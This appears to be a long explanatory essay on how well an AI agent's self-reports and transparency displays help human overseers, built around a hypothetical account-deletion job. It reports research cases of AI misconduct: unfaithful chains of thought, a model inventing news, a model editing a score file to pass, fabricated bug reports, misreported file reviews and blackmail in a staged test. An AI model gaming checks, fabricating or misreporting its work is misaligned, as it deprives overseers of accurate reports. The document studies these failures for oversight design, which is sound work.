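The engineer can check much of the deletion agent's report without trusting the agent. The database shows who uses the 340 owners' folders, and the software that runs the agent records its mode, the files it has opened and the accounts it has deleted. But to find out why the agent counted a particular customer as inactive, or whether it left any doubts out of the plan, she has to rely almost entirely on what the agent tells her.

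A conventional display shows the value of a variable that drives the machine. "HOLD" appeared on the Asiana pilots' screens because the autothrottle was in hold mode. The connection between machine and display can break, but an engineer can trace and test it. A language model generates its account of itself the same way it generates an email or a short story. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that models' training data includes demonstrations of introspection, so models can imitate it without examining anything inside themselves.

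Such an account can go wrong in three ways.

| What goes wrong | Example from the deletion job | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no access to the state it describes | The agent describes a careful comparison of dates that it never made | Change the internal state and see whether the description changes |
| The account leaves out something that affected the result | A manager's remark that the acquired company's customers are "mostly gone" swayed the agent, but its reasons mention only login dates | Add the influence, see whether the result changes, then read the reasons |
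| The report contradicts what the model has represented internally | The agent has registered that an account looks active, but lists it as inactive | Read the internal activity and compare it with the report |

The engineer can't tell these cases apart by reading the explanations, because each is fluent and wrong. Asking for more detail may lead the agent to mention the manager's remark. But if the agent has no access to the state she is asking about, she will only get a longer made-up explanation.

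### Planting a hint

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt that warns models against writing something that was not part of their true reasoning or leaving out something that caused the answer.

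Nobody can compare a model's written reasoning with the whole process inside the model, so researchers introduce one influence that they control. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

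Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases. Its faithfulness rate is 50/200, or 25%. Some switches will be due to chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. If 20 of the 200 switches would have happened without the hint, and the model doesn't mention the hint in any of those 20 cases, the corrected rate is 50/180, or 28%.

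In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models invented justifications for answers that a planted bias had influenced. In 2025 Anthropic ran hint tests on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and both often failed to mention what had driven their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models in Anthropic's study mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result of under 20% for models trained with reinforcement learning. Those models are now old, but later tests follow a similar design.

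*Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a newer study by Young, which tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint. A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. This gap matters more to an overseer than the 87.5% alone, because she will miss most of the acknowledgements if she reads only the final answers. The 87.5% doesn't show that models have become honest since 2025, because a keyword count can include reasoning that mentions the professor only to dismiss him.

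The kind of hint may also affect what a model leaves out. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone who tested R1 only with harmful hints would conclude that it left out almost nothing. Unreported helpful hints can still matter to an overseer. If the deletion agent relied on an existing list of closed accounts without mentioning it, its results would be correct until the list went out of date, and nobody would know to update it.

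Researchers can also tamper with the reasoning itself. According to *Lie to Me*, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes and reworded the text. If a model gives the same answer after someone puts an error into its third step, the answer probably did not depend on that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used a similar method and observed models bypassing their written steps. It concludes that the role of those steps depends on how hard the task is. That makes sense, because a model may be unable to do a long calculation without written steps but doesn't need them for a question it can answer in one go. Written reasoning should therefore be most informative on hard problems, and less informative on easy ones such as the deletion agent's 38,000 decisions about whether an account is inactive.

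OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also says that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

### Planting a concept inside the model

A hint test shows that a model's account is incomplete, but not whether the model could have given a better one. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models have any access to their internal states by putting a known concept into a model's internal activity and asking the model what it noticed.

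A language model processes text in layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded this activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activity while it worked on something else:

new activity = old activity + α × (activity for "bread" − average activity)

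Here α sets the strength of the injection. The researchers told the model in the prompt that they might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection and named the concept. It had to report the injection before using the word for the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from having just written "bread" for no reason.

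Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. None of the standard Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean" and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

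If an agent raises no false alarms in 100 trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be close to 3%. Suppose something is wrong inside the agent in 100 of 10,000 runs, and it detects a fifth of those cases. It would raise 20 correct alarms, but a 3% false-alarm rate on the other 9,900 runs would add 297 false ones. The experiment is too small to show whether an overseer should believe such an alarm.

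Two later studies repeated the test on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500.

| Model | Study | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4–54%, depending on layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
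| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4–32%, depending on layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

### Noticing, guessing or just answering yes

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original. For instance, they asked Qwen whether it detected a feeling of having hands, and at one setting it answered "yes" 29% of the time. At the same setting, it agreed in 16.3% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

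At many layers, Qwen was also as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, which makes its reports at those layers look like suggestibility. At the remaining layers, it reported injections in itself more often than it said yes to any of the control questions, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that it detected something. But the raw detection rates probably overstate how much it detected.

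A model might name an injected concept without having recognised anything, because injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to output the word "bread". If the model could examine the concept, its wrong guesses should at least be related to the right answer, but they were not. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

In a further experiment, Lederman and Mahowald put the injected concept's name into the model's earlier reply. This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection, which suggests that detection and naming work differently. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced the two processes inside Gemma and similarly found that they depend on largely separate parts of the network.

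So a model may detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up the explanation afterwards. If the deletion agent reports that something is unusual, its overseer might be justified in stopping it, but she shouldn't rely on its explanation of what is wrong.

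She can learn even less from a denial. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma, before its later training, reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. The trained version stopped raising false alarms, but its training to refuse certain requests also seems to have suppressed correct reports. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusal, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%.

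In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a similar effect without altering the model. Their Qwen model denied nearly all injections, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting them. After they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment does not clearly separate recognising a concept from being pushed towards naming it. Still, a denial that depends this much on the prompt is poor evidence that the denied state is absent.

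Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a question overseers ask, whether the system meant to do something. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's previous reply, where it made no sense, and asked the model about it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" pattern into its activity before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The model's answer evidently depended on its earlier activity as well as the text, but the intention it reported was one Lindsey had planted.

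All these experiments use simple concepts that researchers insert. They don't test whether an agent can explain why it classed a customer as inactive, a decision that depends on many small influences that arose during ordinary work.

### Reading a belief with a probe

Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, offer a way to check a report without asking the model again. One such tool is the probe, the small classifier that some researchers use to estimate confidence from that activity. A probe for "this customer is still active" would multiply each number in the agent's internal activity by a learned weight and add up the results, with a high total meaning "active". If the agent listed an account as inactive but the probe gave a high total, the software could hold the account for a person to check.

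Training such a probe is harder than it looks. If the company phoned a thousand customers and used their answers as labels, the probe would learn to detect which customers are active, not which ones the agent believes are active. If the agent is right about every account in the training set, labels for the two would be identical, and the probe couldn't learn the difference. The set therefore needs accounts that the agent has misjudged, preferably for several unrelated reasons.

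Even a good probe measures only one concept, chosen by a researcher, and may recover information that the model encodes but does not use (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). For example, the agent's internal activity might encode that a customer's email address belongs to the acquired company without this affecting the decision to delete the account. To test whether the information affects the decision, a researcher has to change it inside the model and see whether the decision changes.

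### Reading the words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed a tool that does not need a separate classifier for each concept. Their "Jacobian lens", or J-lens, looks for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. The Jacobian is a table of rates of change. For a given layer, it shows how much each number in the model's final activity would change if one number in that layer changed slightly. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand varied prompts:

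J = average of (change in final activity / change in this layer's activity)

The researchers multiply a layer's current activity by J and convert the result the way the model normally chooses its next word, which gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, a word can rank high when the model is only ready to use it if the subject comes up. The researchers call the activity made up of a few such word patterns the "J-space".

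Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. When they replaced the "soccer" pattern with an equally strong "rugby" pattern, the model reported that it had thought of rugby. They then repeated the swap across many categories and divided each concept's activity into the part inside the J-space and the rest.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new word reached the model's top five answers |
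|---|---|
| J-lens patterns | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of a concept's variation, yet it controlled most of what the model reported. This is good evidence that models can base some reports on their internal states. But a report can be faithful to those states and still be wrong about the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes a test in which Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. Claude answered French when asked to name the language but continued the passage in fluent Spanish, because the report and the writing depended on different parts of its activity.

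### What the lens found in audits

The J-lens has also revealed cases where a model's output contradicted what it had represented internally. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research and received fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. While it was reading them, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently recognised an attempt to manipulate it, but instead of reporting the attempt, it ignored the results and gave the user made-up news of progress in the field.

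In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. An overseer who saw this reading would have had reason to check the file before relying on the score.

A list of words needs interpretation, though. "Fake" could describe the search results, the values a model is about to enter or the whole situation. In a test designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, "fake" and "fictional" appeared because the model had recognised that the scenario was staged. The words alone could not establish this, so the researchers confirmed it by suppressing the patterns for such words. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning identified the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs.

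Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The lens can name only concepts that match a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, and some of its readings make no sense. Well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space, as Claude's Spanish did, so the researchers don't claim that monitoring it would catch every harmful plan. A suspicious word is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the model has no harmful plan.

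The lens also requires access to the model's internal activity, so the engineer can't use it if the company rents its agent's model from a developer that keeps that activity private. Most of the published results are from Anthropic's tests of its own models, but Anthropic has released code and a demonstration for open models, so other researchers can check whether the method works on them.

### Training models to admit what they did

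Developers can also try to make the reports more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model gives its answer and then produces a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

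During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheats therefore loses nothing by admitting it. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

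Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. This seems to be a share of all answers, not of the answers that broke an instruction. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if half of its answers broke an instruction, and 44% if only a tenth did. Overseers need to know what share of violations the model doesn't confess.

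OpenAI also trained the model with an easily fooled judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to cheat on the answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI argues that this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will satisfy the judge. It may not be easier for a model that is very good at inventing stories. The experiment was also small.

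According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. If so, confessions work least well for mistakes the model doesn't notice, which is where the deletion agent most needs help. It has no billing records, so it could delete hundreds of paying customers and then honestly report that it had followed every instruction.

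Gurnee and colleagues tried a different method in 2026. They interrupted records of unfinished tasks with a request to reflect, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with reflections based on written ethical principles. They did not train it on the tasks themselves, and the tests that followed did not include the request.

One test used 27 records in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one to report. Haiku 4.5 continued each record with a short progress summary. A language model graded the summaries from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. When the researchers suppressed the J-lens patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked mainly through those patterns.

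In a second test, Haiku 4.5 played roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because it refused more often and told the user about the instruction. Suppressing the patterns reversed only part of this improvement. Both results are encouraging, but 27 records of one kind of fabrication are limited evidence that progress reports will be honest in general. Rewarding admissions of failure did not stop OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models from misreporting most of their incomplete file reviews.

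### When an unreliable report is worth having

A report that is often wrong can still help an overseer decide where to look. Suppose an agent seriously departs from its instructions in 100 of 1,000 jobs. It admits this in 80 of them, and it wrongly confesses in 45 of the 900 good jobs. An engineer who checks only the 125 jobs with confessions will find 80 of the 100 bad ones. Of the 875 jobs without a confession, 20 are bad, which is about 2%, compared with 10% of all jobs.

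Now suppose the agent admits only 6 of the 100 departures, which is close to the GPT-5.6 models' record in the file reviews. The clean reports then cover 949 jobs, of which 94 are bad. The risk is still 9.9%, so the engineer learns almost nothing from a clean report. The few confessions may still be useful, since each gives her something specific to check.

An overseer may wrongly treat the two kinds of clean report alike because they read the same. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Such a developer will check the action less carefully, and may end up worse off than if the agent had offered no plan. Defenders of self-reports could answer that people also misdescribe their own reasons, and managers still find it worth asking. But a manager who has worked with someone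 for years has some idea of when to doubt them. An agent's overseer has to build up that knowledge by comparing the agent's reports with what happened, and may have to start again when the model's developer updates it.

The engineer can test some explanations. If the agent's stated reason for deleting an account is that the customer last logged in three years ago, changing the date to yesterday should change its decision, but changing the customer's name should not. Software can run both tests on a copy of the data in rehearsal mode. If the agent still decides to delete the account after the date has changed, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. If the decision changes when only the name is different, a factor missing from the explanation is affecting the decision.

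## What happens when overseers are given this information

The engineer can have an accurate report in front of her and still let the agent delete the wrong customers, because she may not read the report or it may not change what she does. Experimenters who compare displays therefore measure what people know while the system is working, how much mental effort they spend, and whether they make better decisions. The results can be mixed, because a display can teach people more but also slow them down.

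### Measuring awareness

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, hides the screen and asks about the situation. Software then compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) used SAGAT with US Army aviators. The questions included what a row of lights was currently set to (perception), which tasks the automation had handled in the last round (comprehension) and how many seconds remained until the next prompt (projection).

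In the deletion job, an experimenter could blank the engineer's screen at 1:50 and ask how many accounts are gone, whether the agent can restore them, and which batch comes next. Her answers would be objective but would also depend on her memory. If she had forgotten the number of failed deletions but could have found it on the screen in half a second, she would get no credit for that.

In another method, the experimenter leaves the screen visible, asks a question while the person works, and times the answer. A fast answer shows that the person knew the fact or knew where to find it. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the person may have been busy with something more important.

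Self-ratings are the easiest method to use. The Situational Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks people after the task to rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had to give and how well they understood the situation. But people can't take account of things they never noticed, and Endsley's review of 37 studies found that self-ratings matched objective measures very poorly. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment in which a more informative display improved awareness as measured by SAGAT, but SART showed no effect. The paper suggests that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. Similarly, the displays in the Army study made a significant difference to two of the three SAGAT scores and to none of the SART scores.

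Some experimenters also track people's eyes, but a look can mean several things. Vogl and colleagues counted frequent returns to a fast-changing task as a sign of good awareness, and long looks at an automated task as a sign of low trust. Both interpretations are plausible, but the second would count a pilot as mistrustful if she kept checking the automation because she understood its limits.

### How well awareness predicts performance

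Measuring awareness is useful to an employer only if people with more awareness also perform better. Awareness predicted performance in Endsley's 47 studies, but Bakdash and colleagues objected in 2020 that selecting statistically significant results makes the link look stronger than it is.

Suppose the true correlation between awareness and performance is 0.2, and many laboratories each test 30 people. With 30 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant. Fewer than one laboratory in five would get such a result, but a reviewer who collected only those results would see correlations of at least 0.36 every time. If enough laboratories ran the test, she could collect 47 of them. This method also can't show that the theory is wrong, because it leaves out the results that would count against it.

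Bakdash and colleagues then ran their own meta-analysis, a statistical combination of results from many studies, and included non-significant results. They found a positive but modest link between awareness and performance, which varied a lot between studies. A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 would mean that awareness accounts for only 4% or 9% of the variation in performance.

This is less damaging to the theory than it sounds, because a pilot may know exactly what is wrong and have no time to fix it, while another may follow a procedure correctly without understanding why. SAGAT questions may also cover facts that don't matter to the decision. But the dispute gives buyers a good reason to ask suppliers for evidence about decisions, since people who answer more questions correctly with a display may not catch more errors.

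### Mercado's three displays

Mercado and colleagues (2016) directly measured the decisions of participants managing a group of uncrewed vehicles on military missions. A software agent recommended plans but was sometimes wrong, so participants had to decide each time whether to use its recommendation.

The experiment compared three displays based on the Army's SAT model. The first gave basic information about the plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added projected outcomes and their uncertainty, such as uncertainty about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The National Academies report quotes the gains from each addition.

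| Added to the display | Correct use of good recommendations | Correct rejection of bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +11% | +12% |
| Projections and uncertainty | +2% | +14% |

Correct use and correct rejection both rose, so participants had become better at telling good plans from bad ones. If the display had only made them trust the agent more, correct use would have risen but correct rejection would have fallen. Participants also trusted the agent more and didn't report a higher workload.

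How much each addition is worth depends on how often the agent is right. If r is the share of recommendations that are right, and the gains are percentage points, then

gain in correct decisions = r × (gain in correct use) + (1 − r) × (gain in correct rejection)

For an agent that is right 60% of the time, reasoning adds 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 12 = 11.4 points, and projections with uncertainty add 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 14 = 6.8. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, reasoning adds about 11 points and projections with uncertainty add 2.6. These estimates assume that people read the display just as carefully when the agent is nearly always right, which the automation conundrum gives good reason to doubt.

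According to the National Academies, Stowers and colleagues also found that adding information about uncertainty improved performance but did not increase trust. That seems a good outcome, since learning what an agent is unsure about gives people no reason to trust it more overall. Selkowitz and colleagues found that adding predictions improved awareness, performance and trust, but adding uncertainty again did not increase trust. Wright and colleagues found that too much information sometimes made people perform worse, and that the effect depended partly on their personality.

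### When more information makes people agree

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the experiment in which 131 students chose between two vehicles, tested the level of detail in the display as well as confidence labels. Every student used both a sparse display and a full one. The sparse display showed how much weight the system gave to speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The full display also showed which conditions, such as rain, the system had taken into account and how they affected each vehicle. With the full display, the students used the advice more accurately, reached correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload.

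Earlier experiments with similar tasks had less encouraging results. Tatasciore and colleagues found that fuller displays made people better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree with advice whether it was right or wrong. Most of the improvement came from accepting right advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, the fuller display made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, and they rejected less of the wrong advice.

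A rise in overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose advice is right in 75 of 100 cases, and a new display has the effects below.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 75 | 71 of 75 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 81 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 15 |

The engineer would be better off with the old display, because the errors in the deletion job are not equally serious. Wrongly rejecting the agent's advice leaves a dead account in the database for another day, while wrongly accepting it deletes an active customer's account. The new display looks better if all errors are treated as equally serious.

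People may agree more because a detailed display looks like evidence that the system has done its work properly. The National Academies cite experiments in which explanations with no meaningful information raised trust. Agreement also depends on how reliable people expect the system to be. Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of trials how reliable the advice would be. The fuller display helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable system, but it did not remove their tendency to accept wrong advice from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggested that people had not looked at the display closely enough, a small-scale example of the automation conundrum.

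*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested the effects of information and advice separately. Some participants got no additional information about the vehicles, and others got a medium or high amount. Each participant made some choices with a recommendation and some without. More information made decisions faster and easier with or without a recommendation, but significantly more accurate only with one. However, when participants had a recommendation, they were worse at noticing whether the displayed information was accurate, and they seemed to scrutinise it less.

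Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to help. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), when some participants' trust in the system was inappropriate, they received a message that told them to take their time and check the display. The messages did not improve accuracy, but a fuller display did.

Much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of Australian researchers who used versions of the same vehicle task. Their experiments are therefore easy to compare, but they can't show whether the results hold when the overseer has to notice a problem without being asked for a decision.

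### What the reviews conclude

Reviewers who have put such experiments together disagree about how much they prove.

Wickens and colleagues examined 15 studies in 2022 and, according to the National Academies, found significant support for the benefits of transparency. Van de Merwe and colleagues selected 17 experiments in safety-critical fields from 1,714 search results and found a mostly favourable trend. The 2024 experiment with 131 students cites *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) among reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation without increasing time or workload. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

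| Review | Method | Conclusion on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | Review of 15 studies | Improves |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | Systematic review of 17 experiments | Mostly improves, depending on the task |
| Sargent and colleagues | Meta-analysis | More accurate use of automation |
| Rajabiyazdi | Meta-analysis of ten studies | No firm conclusion about the average |

The same results can show a favourable trend and an inconclusive average. Suppose ten experiments find an average improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, but their results have a standard deviation of 0.5. A simple 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.06 to 0.66, so the true average could be zero. Most of the experiments would probably still have found an improvement, so a reviewer who counted them would see a favourable trend. Rajabiyazdi's result therefore shows that the average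 benefit of transparency is uncertain, not that transparency is useless.

The average may matter little if the benefit depends on what people have to do. In six of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people responded to a system's proposals. More information generally helped them accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and none of the six found a change in workload. In five more, people supervised a system and could step in, and the results were also mostly favourable. In the remaining six, people only monitored the system, and the effect was unclear. Three of these monitoring experiments used a robotic squad member, and only one found better awareness. The unclear effect may be due as much to the experiments as to transparency, since participants who had nothing to do gave the experimenters little performance to measure.

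Only two of the 17 experiments found an increase in workload. But just four used people with experience of the job: nuclear control room operators in one, airline pilots in another, and ordinary drivers in two. None of the experiments with military vehicles is known to have used people who operate such vehicles. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and some papers gave so few statistics that van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results numerically.

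The nuclear study, by Skraaning and Jamieson, is especially useful because licensed operators took part in three related experiments. In two of them, the designers put information about the automation next to the plant components it controlled, and in one of those two they also added spoken messages. Operators reported less workload, responded faster and detected more problems. Their awareness improved when the messages included the cause of a failure as well as what had failed. The third experiment used a more independent agent that ran the whole plant and whose actions appeared on separate displays. These displays did not improve awareness or workload, and operators detected fewer problems and checked less information. Both the automation and the layout had changed, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that operators struggled to watch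 the plant and the agent at once, and that the new displays drew their attention away from the plant.

### Twenty-four Army aviators

The Army study, reported in November 2025, also used a separate panel and experienced people. Its 24 aviators had flown an average of almost 2,600 hours. In a simple desktop simulation, they did four tasks at once for ten minutes at a time: keeping a drifting circle on a target, managing fuel tanks, answering radio calls and pressing a button whenever one of four lights came on.

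Automation could take over any of the tasks and did them moderately well, with a target score of 80% or 85%. Software estimated the pilot's workload from the current combination of tasks. When the estimate got too high, the system either suggested automating a task or took the task over without asking. When the estimate fell too low, it did the reverse. The opaque display showed pilots only a row of switches for the automation. The transparent display added a panel with their estimated workload, the thresholds for a change in automation and some settings they could adjust.

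Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload and the opaque one led to better comprehension and projection. They advise the Army to use opaque displays by default in demanding flight and to offer more information in training or on request. Their averages support only part of this.

| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload after the task (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
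| Efficiency at doing several tasks at once | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Score for responding to the lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| SAGAT perception | 0.57 | 0.63 | No |
| SAGAT comprehension | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| SAGAT projection | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |

(The figures average the sessions with suggested and automatic changes. The efficiency and light scores appear in the Army's table with a minus sign, so that higher numbers mean more workload.)

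Only comprehension was clearly better with the opaque display. Pilots rated their workload almost the same with both displays, and the two task measures that differed significantly were better with the transparent one. The Army's text describes the opposite result. A test that combined ten measures did find a significant difference in workload (p = 0.002), but such a test can't show by itself which display was better.

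The projection scores are even harder to explain. Vogl and colleagues state that a higher SAGAT score means better awareness, which would make the transparent display more than twice as good as the opaque one. But they also say they scored numerical answers by their deviation from the true value. If a higher projection score means a larger error, the opaque display was better, as they conclude. Until the laboratory clarifies its scoring, the study is poor evidence for hiding information from pilots.

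The way control was transferred had a clearer effect. Average comprehension was 0.84 when the system suggested a change and the pilot decided, compared with 0.64 when the system made the change itself. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since one question asked which tasks had been under automatic control, and pilots who had operated the switches themselves would remember that more easily. Still, an overseer needs to know which tasks the machine has taken over, and asking her to approve the change seems to be a good way to make sure she does.

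Even if the Army's conclusions are right, they don't contradict Mercado's. In Mercado's experiment, the extra information described a plan that participants had to accept or reject, so reading it was part of the work. The Army's panel explained when the automation would take over a task. Pilots could not use it to steer the circle or to tell whether the automation had made a mistake on the radio. They also had four other things to watch, including lights that went out after five seconds. Information seems most likely to be worth the attention it takes when the overseer can use it in the decision she is making.

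### How much to report

Designers usually settle the length of a report by judgement. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, propose a mathematical method instead. Its aim is to choose the report Z that gives the highest value of

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

Here X is the full detail that the system could report, Y is what the reader needs to work out, and Z is the report. I(Y;Z) is how much information the report gives about Y, and I(X;Z) is how much of the original detail it contains. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The number β sets how heavily detail counts against a report, so a designer would set it higher for a busier reader.

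Suppose the accounts on the deletion list fall into eight equally common groups, four of them safe to delete and four not. A report that names each account's group contains three bits of detail per account, while one that only labels each account "safe" or "unsafe" contains one. Both give the engineer the one bit she needs. If β is 0.2, the long report scores 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 and the short one scores 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. If β is above 1, both scores are negative and it is best to send no report.

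Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match what people experience. They explained an agent's reward function, which gives the value of each outcome to the agent, by grouping features with similar rewards. They showed people these explanations in two settings, moving through a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both, people reported a higher workload when the explanations were more complex. They understood less about how the agent valued different features when the explanations allowed less accurate predictions of the reward. Another measure of understanding, based on how the agent should behave, matched the theory only in the grid. Sanneman and colleagues note that the explanations for the coloured samples were harder to take in visually, a difficulty not included in the formula.

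The formula also gives rare facts almost no weight. If one account in a thousand belongs to a paying customer, identifying those accounts adds about 0.011 bits of information per account. A report that omits them therefore scores almost as well as one that includes them, even though they are the accounts the engineer most needs to see. Measuring the error in predicted reward, as Sanneman and colleagues do in their experiments, helps because a mistake about a seriously harmful outcome counts as a large error. But someone still has to specify which outcomes are seriously harmful.

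### When to report it

The same facts can help or distract overseers depending on when they receive them. Miller would inform busy overseers before or after the work, while Endsley would inform them during it, because a learning system can change after a briefing. The experiments above don't settle the disagreement, because none gave people the same information at different times.

During the work, a system can report continuously, at set stages or on demand. A continuous display is always available, but it takes up space and attention even when nothing has changed. Staged reports arrive at certain points, such as before a risky step, and depend on the designer choosing those points well. On-demand reports take up no space or attention until someone asks for them, but an overseer who has lost track may not realise that she needs to ask. Vogl and colleagues recommend reports on demand, but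 they compared only a panel that was always visible with no panel.

The deletion job could use all of these.

| When | What the engineer gets | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Before the job | The goal, the missing billing records, the fact that deletion is permanent | She has time to change the plan |
| Continuously | Accounts deleted and the next batch, on one line | These change all night |
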